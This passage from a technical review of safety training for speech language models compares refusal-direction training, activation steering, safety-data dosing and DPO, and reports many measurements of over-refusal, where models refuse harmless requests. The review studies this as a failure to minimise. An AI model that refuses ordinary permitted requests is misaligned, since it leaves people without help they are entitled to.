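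Without the weight penalty, over-refusal rose in every model and safety hardly changed. Over-refusal rose most in Qwen2-Audio, from 2.06% to 9.14%, nearly as high as after first-token training. In Qwen-Audio, the penalty mostly protected helpfulness. The penalty is easy to add but isn't sufficient by itself, because the supervised variants also used it and still refused many harmless questions. The paper has no supervised run without the penalty, so we don't know how much it helped there. The two kinds of task loss also have different scales, so the same penalty may have constrained one method more than the other.

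The share of vector entries to keep is another control. Raising it from 12.5% to 51% cut Qwen-Audio's harmful-response rate on audio with a prompt from 21.14% to 7.54% and raised over-refusal from 1.37% to 2.51%. For Qwen2-Audio, keeping 51% gave 3.89% over-refusal, so Yang, Qu and colleagues chose to keep 25%. They seem to have chosen this share using the same benchmark they report, so the 2.06% is probably a little optimistic.

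The models mostly kept their other abilities. Transcription word error rates fell slightly in the two newer models but rose from 8.96% to 10.72% in Qwen-Audio. Some translation scores rose and others fell, by up to two points.

These runs all paired recordings with written prompts. In one more run, Yang, Qu and colleagues also converted the prompts to speech, so that Qwen2.5-Omni trained on audio alone. The model's harmful-response rate on audio fell from 8.63% to 1.60%, its over-refusal rate rose from 1.49% to 2.17%, and its score on VoiceBench, a test of spoken conversation, fell from 73.42 to 72.24. RRS therefore doesn't seem to depend on the written prompt.

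The main limitation is that all three models come from the Qwen family and usually start a refusal with "I". A model with more varied refusals would need a different target, and over-refusal could increase in a language where ordinary answers often start in the first person. The test also used plain harmful questions without jailbreaks.

### Steering the activations and leaving the weights alone

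*SARSteer* (2026) requires no training. It adds a fixed vector to the backbone's activations each time the model runs, so developers can adjust the vector's strength or switch it off.

The method takes 100 spoken harmful questions and runs each one twice, once normally and once with "I cannot assist with that" appended to the written prompt. At each layer, the average difference between the two runs gives a refusal vector v̂. Adding v̂ directly would also make harmless questions look like candidates for refusal. *SARSteer* therefore collects activations from 100 harmless counterparts and uses principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which they vary most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, it removes the overlapping part and adds what is left to the activation h:

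$$\hat v_\perp=(I-UU^\top)\hat v,\qquad h'=h+\alpha\hat v_\perp$$

The strength α is 0.1 by default. The harmless questions are close rewrites of harmful ones, much like those in Mirror, so such rewrites are useful here too, even though the model's weights don't change.

The over-refusal results are clearest on three newer models, tested with 250 spoken harmful questions and their 250 counterparts. Each cell gives the harmful-response rate followed by the over-refusal rate, in per cent. AdaShield is a written safety prompt adapted from vision models.

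| Model | No defence | AdaShield | *SARSteer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 42.0 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 54.4 | 31.2 / 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 7.2 / 1.0 | 3.6 / 55.2 | 5.2 / 1.6 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 34.0 / 0.4 | 2.4 / 54.0 | 30.0 / 0.8 |

Steering added almost no refusals of harmless requests, but its safety gains on these models were modest. Qwen2.5-Omni still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. The rate of harmful answers fell much more on Qwen2-Audio, from 51.6% to 10.8%.

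Because AdaShield causes high over-refusal, testing Roh and colleagues' written instruction on harmless requests is more urgent, although its wording differs from AdaShield's and the 54% may not apply to it. General benchmarks can miss this problem. On Qwen2-Audio, a second safety prompt raised refusals of the close counterparts from 21.6% to 63.6%, but raised refusals on AIR-Bench only from 1.23% to 2.64%.

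*SARSteer* summarises both refusal rates as

$$\mathrm{BRR}=\frac{1+R_{\text{harmful}}-R_{\text{harmless}}}{2}$$

Like the net safety improvement, this "balanced refusal rate" gives the two errors equal weight. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50%. For Kimi-Audio, steering raised the score from 61.4% to 88.8%. For MiDashengLM, it eliminated harmful answers on the same questions but lowered the score from 57.2% to 53.2%. At that score, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions are only 6.4 points apart. Voxtral's score also fell slightly.

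The refusal counts come from matching keywords, including phrases as common as "avoid" and "It's important to note", so a helpful answer that advises someone to avoid a risk would count as a refusal. A language model judged whether answers were harmful, and it erred towards caution. In a check of 500 responses, it labelled 43 as unsafe that human annotators considered safe, and missed three that they considered unsafe.

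*SARSteer* also includes the only direct comparison with RRS, on Qwen2-Audio. After RRS training on the 100-pair sample, the model gave harmful answers to 52.4% of the test questions, compared with 51.6% before training and 10.8% with steering. The paper attributes the failure to the small amount of data, since the original RRS experiments used 1,400 questions, but it doesn't report a run with the larger set.

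## How much safety data to add, and when

RRS succeeded with Yang, Qu and colleagues' 1,400 questions and failed with 100 pairs, but the two experiments differed in more than the amount of data. A limited search found no study that varies only the amount of spoken safety data. The evidence on amount therefore comes from text models, and the most useful comparison of timing comes from a vision model.

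### What "amount" can mean

"More safety data" can mean more distinct harmful requests, more voices per request, a larger share of the training mixture, or more passes over the same recordings. Suppose a developer records n distinct requests in v voices each and adds them to N ordinary speech examples. The safety data's share of the mixture is

$$r=\frac{nv}{N+nv},\qquad\text{so}\qquad nv=\frac{rN}{1-r}$$

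After e passes, the model has trained on each request v × e times. As with text replay, the share also sets the weight of the safety loss relative to the speech loss.

With 100,000 ordinary spoken instruction pairs, making safety data 1% of the total mix takes about 1,010 safety pairs (100,000 × 0.01/0.99), and making it 5% takes about 5,263. If half of those 5,263 pairs are benign counterparts, about 2,630 are refusals.

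Hours of audio are a poor measure of a safety set because they don't distinguish extra voices from extra requests. If 1,000 harmful requests are each read aloud in four voices, at five seconds per recording, the result is 4,000 recordings, which total about 5.6 hours and make up 3.8% of the mixture. The set still has only 1,000 distinct requests, and the model trains on each one 12 times over three passes. Recording 4,000 requests in one voice each would give the same hours and the same share but four times as many requests. Extra voices should make refusals depend less on who is speaking, while extra requests cover more kinds of harm.

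The share can be much smaller when counted in tokens. If refusals average 25 tokens and ordinary answers average 150, the 4,000 recordings account for only 0.7% of the response tokens.

### Dose curves in text models

The usual starting point is a curve in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA 7B and two other base models for four passes over 20,000 general examples from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples paired harmful requests, taken from a public set of attempts to provoke a chatbot, with responses written by GPT-3.5, most of which were refusals.

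When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Its average harmfulness score began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the training mixture) reduced it substantially. Scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed, even with 2,000 safety examples.

Over-refusal also increased with the amount of safety data. With 2,000 safety examples, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few harmless requests of this kind. They also found that models whose safety examples were all questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose examples were all instructions or an equal mix of both.

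Because the general data stayed at 20,000 examples, the number of safety examples and their share rose together, so the curve doesn't show which one matters. For a mixture with 100,000 speech examples, 500 to 1,000 refusals should be enough if the number matters, but if the share matters, keeping the same ratio requires 2,500 to 5,000.

A newer experiment, *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), adds a little evidence. It mixed 256 to 2,048 safety examples from the same dataset with only 1,024 Alpaca examples, so safety data made up 20% to 67% of the mixture. Kim and Kim trained four base models on three versions of the safety responses: only a stock refusal, only an explanation of why the request was harmful, or both.

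At 256 examples, no model complied with more than 6% of the harmful requests on either test set, so larger doses had little left to improve. The cost in harmless requests kept growing in many of the runs. The table gives the percentage of harmless lookalike prompts that two of the models did not fully answer:

| Model and training responses | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, refusal only | 54 | 68 | 75 | 82 |
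| Refusal and explanation | 60 | 63 | 64 | 66 |
| Explanation only | 35 | 29 | 33 | 34 |
| **Mistral 7B**, refusal only | 45 | 53 | 54 | 57 |
| Refusal and explanation | 48 | 49 | 49 | 52 |
| Explanation only | 24 | 29 | 31 | 34 |

The judge counted helpful answers with a disclaimer as refusals, so the over-refusal rates are high and their trends are more informative than their levels. Over-refusal was most sensitive to the amount of safety data with stock refusals, and much less sensitive in Llama with explanations alone.

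In this experiment, 256 safety examples caused about as much over-refusal as 2,000 did for Bianchi and colleagues. The 256 examples were 20% of their mixture and the 2,000 were 9%, which suggests that over-refusal depends more on the share of safety examples than on their number. This evidence is weak because the models, prompts and judges all differed, but it is a reason not to make the repair data mostly refusals.

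The results for explanations may not carry over to restoring a speech model's refusals, because Kim and Kim began with base models. Those had no established way of refusing, whereas a speech model's backbone usually has one worth keeping.

Extra passes over the training data seem to have much the same effect as extra data. Lu, Xu and colleagues followed Bianchi's recipe to mix refusals with Alpaca examples. After training on this mixture, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, and one with 1.5 billion resisted 75%. As training continued, the models resisted more harmful prompts but also refused more harmless ones that resembled them, so stopping earlier is one way to reduce the amount of safety training without discarding any requests.

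The contents of the safety set can matter as much as its size. In *Safety for Whom?*, training Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion lowered unsafe responses on three broader benchmarks from 26.26% to 0.14%, but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%. Adding pairs of harmful and harmless requests cut over-refusal on held-out pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful requests in those pairs fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. In a separate comparison, replacing another model's responses with checked responses from the model being trained cut over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%.

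### When more safety data does harm

All of these curves depend on good safety examples. *DataRx* shows the effect of using poor ones. It fine-tuned three safety-trained text models on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The task sets held roughly 7,000 to 10,000 examples, so each run included only about 70 to 100 safety examples, each used once.

Average harmful-response rates over the seven tasks, in per cent:

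| Safety data, 1% | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 19.06 | 78.75 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23 | 50.08 | 88.31 |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.70 | 12.29 | 62.43 |
| Aegis, random | 7.50 | 13.77 | 37.77 |
| Aegis, selected | 4.31 | 4.64 | 29.96 |

Fewer than about 100 random BeaverTails examples nearly tripled Llama 3's rate, while a similar number from Aegis cut it by more than half. In another test, with school mathematics as the task, adding more BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data helped greatly, but adding more sometimes raised the rate again. *DataRx* suggests that the models overfitted to the few kinds of risk in the selected examples. Over-refusal generally rose wherever safety improved.

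Some of the bad examples are easy to recognise. In one, the question is about slipping an insect into someone's food and the response plays along, although the model being trained had refused to answer.

The selection method looks for requests where the training response would correct the model. Let h(d) be a layer's activation at the end of a request and its response, d. Let C_r be the average activation for 100 refusals of harmful requests, and C_c the average for 100 harmful answers. The refusal score, averaged over all L layers, is

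$$R(d)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\big(h^l(d),C_r^l\big)-\cos\big(h^l(d),C_c^l\big)\right]$$

The method computes R with the dataset's response and with the model's own response to the same request, then keeps the examples with the largest difference. A request scores low if the model already refuses it or if the dataset's response isn't a refusal.

A simpler experiment tested the idea without the scores by dividing Aegis requests into those the model refused and those it answered unsafely, with the same stock refusal as the target for every request. Training on the requests the model had answered made all three models safer. A developer could do the same for speech by playing each candidate recording to the adapted model and keeping the ones it answers harmfully. The developer should also keep some requests it already refuses, to preserve that behaviour. The selected set needs benign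 counterparts too, because Gupta and colleagues found that choosing the hardest jailbreaks increased over-refusal.

The right amount of safety data may also depend on the ordinary training data. Adding a 1% share of randomly chosen Aegis examples lowered Mistral's harmful-response rate from 90.27% to 27.85% after mathematics training, but only from 81.92% to 80.71% after training on program code. Speech instruction tuning may differ from both, so a percentage from a text experiment is only a starting point. Some averages also differ between the paper's tables. For Llama 3 with selected BeaverTails examples, the average is 13.70% in one table and 17.19% in another, so small differences deserve little weight.

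### During adaptation or afterwards

Developers can mix the safety data into the speech training or train on it afterwards to repair the model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, compared these two approaches for a model that learned to take images. They started from Llama 2 Chat, a safety-trained text model, and removed unsafe text and images from the visual training data. They then trained one model on the visual instructions mixed with VLGuard, a dataset of safety examples with images, and another on the visual instructions first and VLGuard afterwards.

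All figures are percentages:

| Model | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, with images | Refusals of harmless text prompts | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 10.4 | – | 68.0 | – |
| After visual training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Safety data mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Safety data afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |

Mixing in the safety data nearly eliminated harmful answers to requests with images and barely changed over-refusal, but it did not repair most of the safety damage on text-only requests. The later safety stage repaired the damage on both kinds of request, but it also made the model refuse nearly three quarters of the harmless text prompts.

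The increase in over-refusal from 19.6% to 73.2% is partly a return to the original model's behaviour. Llama 2 Chat refused 68% of the same harmless prompts before visual training, which removed most of those refusals along with the useful ones. The later safety stage then raised the rate slightly above its original level. A speech developer who measures only the adapted model could mistake a return of old refusals for a new problem caused by the safety data.

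Most of the drop in accuracy on image tasks comes from one benchmark, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. The other two fell by about three and five points. On the benchmark with the large drop, the model may have refused the questions or stopped using the required answer format, rather than lost its ability to interpret images.

Lee and colleagues conclude that visual training and safety training pull the model in different directions. But their comparison changes the share of safety data as well as its timing. VLGuard was part of the data in the mixed run and all of it in the later stage. A fairer test would use the same safety examples at the same share in both runs, which means including ordinary examples in the later stage.

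They recommend averaging the weights of two models instead, with 40% from the model that had the later safety stage and 60% from one with further visual training. The merged model was about as safe as the first and kept most of the second's ability with images. However, they chose the 40% by measuring harmful answers and task accuracy, but not over-refusal. In Hsiao and colleagues' speech model, merging preserved question answering much less effectively than replay did.

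Adding safety data in a repair stage after speech adaptation is easier to study than mixing it in during adaptation. Every repair run can start from the same adapted model, whereas testing five amounts of safety data during adaptation means repeating the speech training five times. A repair stage is also the only option for someone working with a released model. It should include ordinary speech examples to limit forgetting of speech skills and keep refusals from dominating the mixture. Mixing safety data into the original training makes more sense for a developer who has to run that training anyway. That developer can use the repair experiments to choose how much to add.

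### Changing the constraint during training

Instead of changing the amount of data, a developer can limit how far each training step moves the model. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary that limit according to the risk of each batch in text models. Write π for the original model and p_θ for the one in training. The loss at step t is

$$L_t=(1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,\pi\big),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

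L_task is the usual loss on the training responses, and s_t is a risk score between 0 and 1. The score comes either from a linear classifier applied to the model's activations before it answers, or from another language model that rates its answers. The divergence is large when the new model often gives responses that the original rarely gave. If the penalty's weight can range from 0.1 to 0.9, it is 0.14 for a batch with a risk score of 0.05 and 0.82 for one with a score of 0.9.

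In their main experiment, Goel and colleagues trained five models for 20 passes on 300 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Ordinary training raised harmful-response rates to about 97%. Constrained training kept them between 4.3% and 14.0% without the adaptive weight, and between 1.7% and 9.1% with it. Adding the weight lowered the rate in four models and left it unchanged in the fifth. These results don't include how often the models refused harmless requests.

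Speech adaptation poses a different problem because its training data is usually harmless. If harmless recordings get low risk scores, the penalty stays near its minimum while the model loses its refusals. Adding harmful requests would raise the scores, but on those batches the loss would give less weight to the refusals in the data and more to staying close to the reference model π. If π is a speech model that already answers harmful requests, the penalty preserves the behaviour the developer wants to remove. The method would need a reference that refuses, such as the text backbone given a transcript.

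### Finding the smallest sufficient amount

A developer can determine how much safety data to add by experiment. Before training, it helps to choose the highest acceptable harmful-response and over-refusal rates, and to hold out spoken harmful requests and benign counterparts for testing. It also helps to test on more than one set of harmful requests, because results can differ between sets. In one of Roh and colleagues' runs, Kimi-Audio's harmful-response rate rose by 38 points on AdvBench but fell by two on SafetyBench.

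The training examples should come from one checked pool, in nested sets of, say, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 distinct harmful requests, each with the same mix of harm categories. The ratio of harmless to harmful requests should stay fixed. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) keeps it at two to one in text models while varying the number of jailbreaks, and draws every refusal from the same 20 templates. The number of voices per request, the ordinary speech data and the number of training steps should also stay the same across runs. A run with the same number of steps but no safety data shows the effect of further speech training alone.

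This series still raises the number of requests and their share together. A few extra runs can separate them:

| Distinct harmful requests | Voices per request | Recordings | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Baseline |
| 250 | 4 | 1,000 | Fewer requests, more voices |
| 250 | 1, repeated four times | 1,000 | Fewer requests, same recordings repeated |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | Fewer requests and a smaller share |

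If the first two runs give similar results on new requests, adding voices can replace some of the work of writing more requests. If the second run does better than the third, the benefit comes from different voices rather than repetition. Saving the model after each pass makes it possible to measure the effect of the number of passes without more training runs.

Each amount of safety data needs at least three training runs with different random seeds, because harmful-response rates can jump between similar training sets, as they did for Kimi-Audio. With 520 harmful test requests and a true harmful-response rate of 2%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points either way, so the test set is too small to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 2.5%.

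The developer then plots both error rates against the number of distinct harmful requests, using a logarithmic horizontal axis and showing every run as a point. The amount needed is the smallest number of requests at which every run meets both limits. If harmful answers don't fall as the number rises, the developer should check the training responses before adding more. If harmful answers fall but over-refusal exceeds its limit before they meet theirs, it's better to try adding benign counterparts or training for fewer passes. The chosen amount then needs one more test on requests not used to choose it, because it may have passed by chance.

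## Preference optimisation on spoken examples

Supervised training on a spoken refusal makes that refusal more likely. This lowers the total probability of all other responses, but the loss doesn't specifically target the harmful answer that the model would otherwise give. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both the refusal, as the preferred response, and the harmful answer, as the rejected one.

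### The loss for one spoken request

With a recording as input, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(a,x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid a,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid a,x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid a,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid a,x)}\right)\right]$$

D is the set of training pairs, a is the recording, and x is the written prompt, which is empty when the request is only audio. y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. p_θ is the model being trained, and p_ref is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of p_θ from before DPO began. The logistic function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The coefficient β controls how far the model can move from the reference, and smaller values allow larger changes.

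Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss for text from a reinforcement learning problem in which the model maximises the reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The best model for a given reward multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for r gives β times the log-ratio plus a term that is the same for every response to that request. This term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, so developers can train on pairs without fitting a separate reward model.

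One pair worked by hand shows the scale of the numbers. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, both log-ratios are 0, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose that later the log-ratio is +2 for the refusal and −3 for the harmful answer. The refusal is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference, and the harmful answer about one twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the margin m inside the logistic function and the loss are

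$$m=0.1\times\left[2-(-3)\right]=0.5,\qquad -\log\sigma(0.5)=\log\left(1+e^{-0.5}\right)\approx 0.474$$

The gradient for a single pair shows what DPO adds to supervised training:

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_w\mid a,x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_l\mid a,x)\right]$$

Supervised training only raises the probability of the preferred answer y_w, while preference optimisation also has a term that lowers the probability of the harmful answer y_l. The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.38 for the worked pair, so training has less effect on pairs that the model has already learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this factor could cause a model's output to degenerate.

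The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A log-ratio of −1 for the refusal and −6 for the rejected response gives the same loss of 0.474, although the refusal is now only 37% as probable as before. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, which may be garbled. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists work on this problem under the name "likelihood displacement". Recording the two log-ratios separately during training reveals this shift, which can't be detected from the loss alone.

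### The reference model

DPO shifts the odds between two responses, starting from the reference model's odds. In the worked pair, the log-ratios differ by 5, so the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer have risen by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the reference is a damaged speech model that would choose the refusal over that answer once in 100 times, multiplying its odds of 1 to 99 by 148 gives a refusal about 60% of the time. If supervised training had first raised the refusal's share to 90%, the same factor would give 99.9%. The DPO loss is 0.474 in both cases because it depends only on the change in odds, so the reference should be the checkpoint after supervised training on refusals.

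Another reason, given by Rafailov and colleagues, is that the loss works best when the reference model would plausibly generate the responses in the pairs. They use the supervised model as the reference when one is available, and otherwise first train a reference model on the preferred responses.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports a matching result in text models. They trained a prefix of 50 artificial tokens without changing the model's weights. Supervised training alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, while DPO alone improved safety but degraded the text. Supervised training followed by DPO did well on both safety and fluency.

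### Building pairs from the model's own answers

The developer plays each spoken request to the supervised checkpoint, samples several answers, and has a judge label them. For a harmful request, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. For a benign counterpart, the preferred response is a helpful answer and the rejected one is a needless refusal. The requests below come from *SARSteer*, and the responses are illustrative.

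| Recording | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How can I make a fake bank statement? | I can't help you make a fake statement. If you need proof of income, your bank or employer can provide it. | An answer explaining how to alter a real statement |
| How can I obtain an official bank statement? | You can download one from your online banking, or ask for a printed copy at a branch. | I can't help with that. |

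After successful supervised training, a model may give few harmful answers that can serve as rejected responses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) applied this procedure to a multilingual text model. Its supervised data contained 91,642 examples of harmful prompts, but its preference data contained only 1,758 pairs for such prompts, because the fine-tuned model never complied with most of them. The project chose not to use harmful answers from another model. For harmless prompts, it used a natural over-refusal as the rejected response where one existed and otherwise forced the model to produce one.

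A speech developer whose model produces too few harmful answers for preference pairs could sample more answers per recording, or take harmful answers from the checkpoint before supervised training, whose answers should still resemble the current model's. The shortage may also mean that DPO can improve little on harmful requests and would mostly help by correcting needless refusals.

*ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for vision models, takes the opposite approach to sampling and collects one answer from each of nine models for every one of its 53,101 queries, to avoid depending on a single model's style. Two reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, then score the answers. The resulting pairs are more varied, but they will include many answers that the model being repaired would rarely write.

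Weak or mislabelled pairs need removing. Arif and colleagues use a risk score S and keep a pair only if it passes two tests:

$$\left|S(y_l)-S(y_w)\right|>\tau_{\text{margin}},\qquad S(y_w)<\tau_{\text{winner}}$$

The margin test removes pairs whose responses are about equally risky. The other test removes pairs in which even the preferred response is unsafe. Dropping the absolute value would be safer, because a pair with reversed labels can also have a large gap.

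These filters don't work for benign counterparts. A helpful answer about bank statements and a refusal to discuss them both carry almost no risk, so the margin test would discard the pair. A score that includes helpfulness avoids this. Under the judging guidelines in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, a helpful answer to a harmless request scores 0.95 to 1.00, an overcautious refusal scores 0.50 to 0.70, and harmful detail scores 0.30 or less. The gap between a helpful answer and a refusal is then at most 0.5 for a harmless request, so these pairs need a lower threshold than pairs for harmful requests.

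### Why harmless requests need pairs too

If every pair prefers a refusal, the model can lower the loss by refusing everything. Consider a model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so training can only add the same amount c to the log-odds of refusing each of them. With n_h harmful pairs and n_b harmless ones, the total loss is

$$L(c)=n_h\log\left(1+e^{-\beta c}\right)+n_b\log\left(1+e^{\beta c}\right)$$

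Without harmless pairs, the loss keeps falling as c rises. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless pairs, it is lowest at c = 0, so a general tendency to refuse does not help, and the model can improve only by learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Setting the derivative to zero gives e^{βc} = n_h/n_b, which means that the odds of refusing change by a factor of

$$e^{c}=\left(\frac{n_h}{n_b}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

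With twice as many harmful pairs as harmless ones and β = 0.1, the factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This greatly exaggerates the effect, because a real model distinguishes most harmful requests from harmless ones and training stops long before this optimum. But the calculation shows why the balance of pairs matters when β is small. A large surplus of harmless pairs, which a successful supervised stage can easily produce, similarly pushes the model towards answering everything.

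### Preference training in text models

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) report the most striking figures on over-refusal in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. They used 10,000 examples machine-translated from the English dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, 3,000 of which people had corrected. After supervised training, they applied DPO and tested the model on 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts, with Gemini as the judge.

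All figures are percentages. The quality score gives full credit for high-quality language and half credit for medium.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, 3,000 corrected examples | 100 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| The same, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
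| SFT, all 10,000 examples | 100 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| The same, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

With the corrected data, DPO cut false refusals from 40.5% to 11.0% while the model still refused every harmful prompt, by the study's measure. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns to refuse fluently from supervised training, but learns when to refuse from DPO.

The study's examples cast doubt on that conclusion. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model did not refuse after DPO, but made up a history of the brand. The judge labels a response safe if it contains nothing harmful, so incoherent text counts towards the 100%. Lemofouet and colleagues recognise this problem in the untrained model, and the results after DPO look almost the same on every measure. Some of the answers are also nearly identical, and both models answered one Hausa question in Chinese.

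It is also unclear why DPO would reduce false refusals here. The preference pairs came from a safety dataset, and the study describes no pairs that reward answering a harmless request. Lemofouet and colleagues suggest that DPO widens the gap between refusing and complying, but that should lead to more refusals. A simpler explanation is that DPO undid most of the supervised training. A good first test of this would be to check whether the supervised adapter was still active in those runs.

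The false-refusal and helpfulness figures are also inconsistent. If the judge rated every harmless response as helpful, partly helpful or refused, and 11% were refusals, the helpfulness score could not be below 44.5%, yet it is 25.5%. The false-refusal figure must therefore leave out many unhelpful non-answers. The reported 29.5-point drop is poor evidence that DPO makes refusals more precise, because a speech model that misunderstands its input could produce the same pattern.

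The 7,000 uncorrected examples helped supervised training but made almost no difference to DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to pairs in which both responses were safe and differed only in quality, since the model learns little from such pairs about when to refuse.

By contrast, *Suan* (2026), which tests a modified objective on eight text models, reports that standard preference optimisation methods, including DPO, often cause over-refusal and reduce general ability. Using DPO instead of supervised training therefore doesn't by itself determine how many harmless requests a model will refuse.

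The wording of the preferred refusal also matters. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the video company Bilibili. For its safety pairs, they compared refusals from a human-written collection, paired with the model's ordinary answers as the rejected responses, with refusals that the supervised model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. They report that the human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, whereas the model's own refusals did not. They attribute this to the high perplexity of the human-written text under the supervised model.

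This makes sense given how the gradient depends on each token's probability. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 95% and 0.98 for one with a probability of 2%. In a refusal that the model wrote itself, most tokens are already likely once the refusal has begun, so training acts mainly on the decision to refuse. When the wording is unfamiliar, much of the training changes the model's style, and this change can spread to other requests.

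Li and colleagues used more than 100,000 pairs in total for writing, instruction following and safety, with β = 0.1 and one pass over the data. They give no refusal rates for either scheme, so the size of the difference is unknown. On their general test, which gives some idea of side effects, the average score rose from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3 after DPO, but the score for knowledge questions fell from 2.218 to 2.123.

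### Preference training in speech models

Few studies have tried safety training on speech models. *SARSteer* names only two earlier attempts to make them safer, neither of which tested DPO. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (2024) describes safety alignment as underexplored.

The nearest result comes from Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*. They worked with Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. They let many people talk to it freely, transcribed the conversations and discarded the users' audio. A language model then found problematic replies and suggested better ones, and TTS software generated new audio for both sides of the conversation. This produced more than 150,000 preference pairs about the content and timing of Moshi's replies.

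Preference training improved results by an average of 6.9% on two safety benchmarks and 3.1% on three question-answering benchmarks. In one example, a user asks how to break into a house to steal something. The original model offers tips, while the trained model declines and invites another question.

This shows that preference training on synthetic speech can make a spoken model safer. But the pairs came from general conversation, where harmful requests were only one of many problems. The 6.9% compares models before and after that training, so it doesn't separate the effect of the rejected answers from the effect of the better replies. An average safety gain also doesn't show how many harmless requests the model refuses.

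Lu, Peng and colleagues' SEA experiments come closer to comparing the two training methods, though they used optimised audio embeddings instead of recordings. Supervised training made Qwen2-Audio somewhat safer on fully spoken requests than DPO did, while DPO damaged speech understanding less. Neither result takes over-refusal into account.

DPO has also worked on audio for tasks other than refusal. In *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model that transcribes talks using its own transcripts of earlier sentences as context. They selected training recordings on which the model got more than 20% of the words wrong. The correct transcript was the preferred response, the model's own attempt was the rejected one, and the frozen supervised checkpoint was the reference model. With two earlier sentences as context, DPO lowered the word error rate from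 5.47% to 5.17%, while more supervised training on the same recordings raised it to 6.10%.

DPO also beat the extra supervised training in the other five settings with one to three earlier sentences. This supports the idea that penalising a model's own mistakes helps more than only showing it the right answer. However, Guo and colleagues used a larger effective batch for DPO and reduced the strength of the DPO adapter after training. They describe no such reduction for the supervised adapter, so the comparison may favour DPO.

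In *Voxtral* (2025), Mistral AI applied DPO to two speech models to improve their answers. In an online version, the model being trained generates two new answers for each example, and a text reward model ranks them using a transcript in place of the audio. DPO improved the answers both with and without this online step, but the online version was more effective. The same method could rank refusals, and new samples would keep the preference pairs up to date as the model changed. But a reward model that receives only the transcript would miss harm that depends on the speaker's voice or on background sounds.

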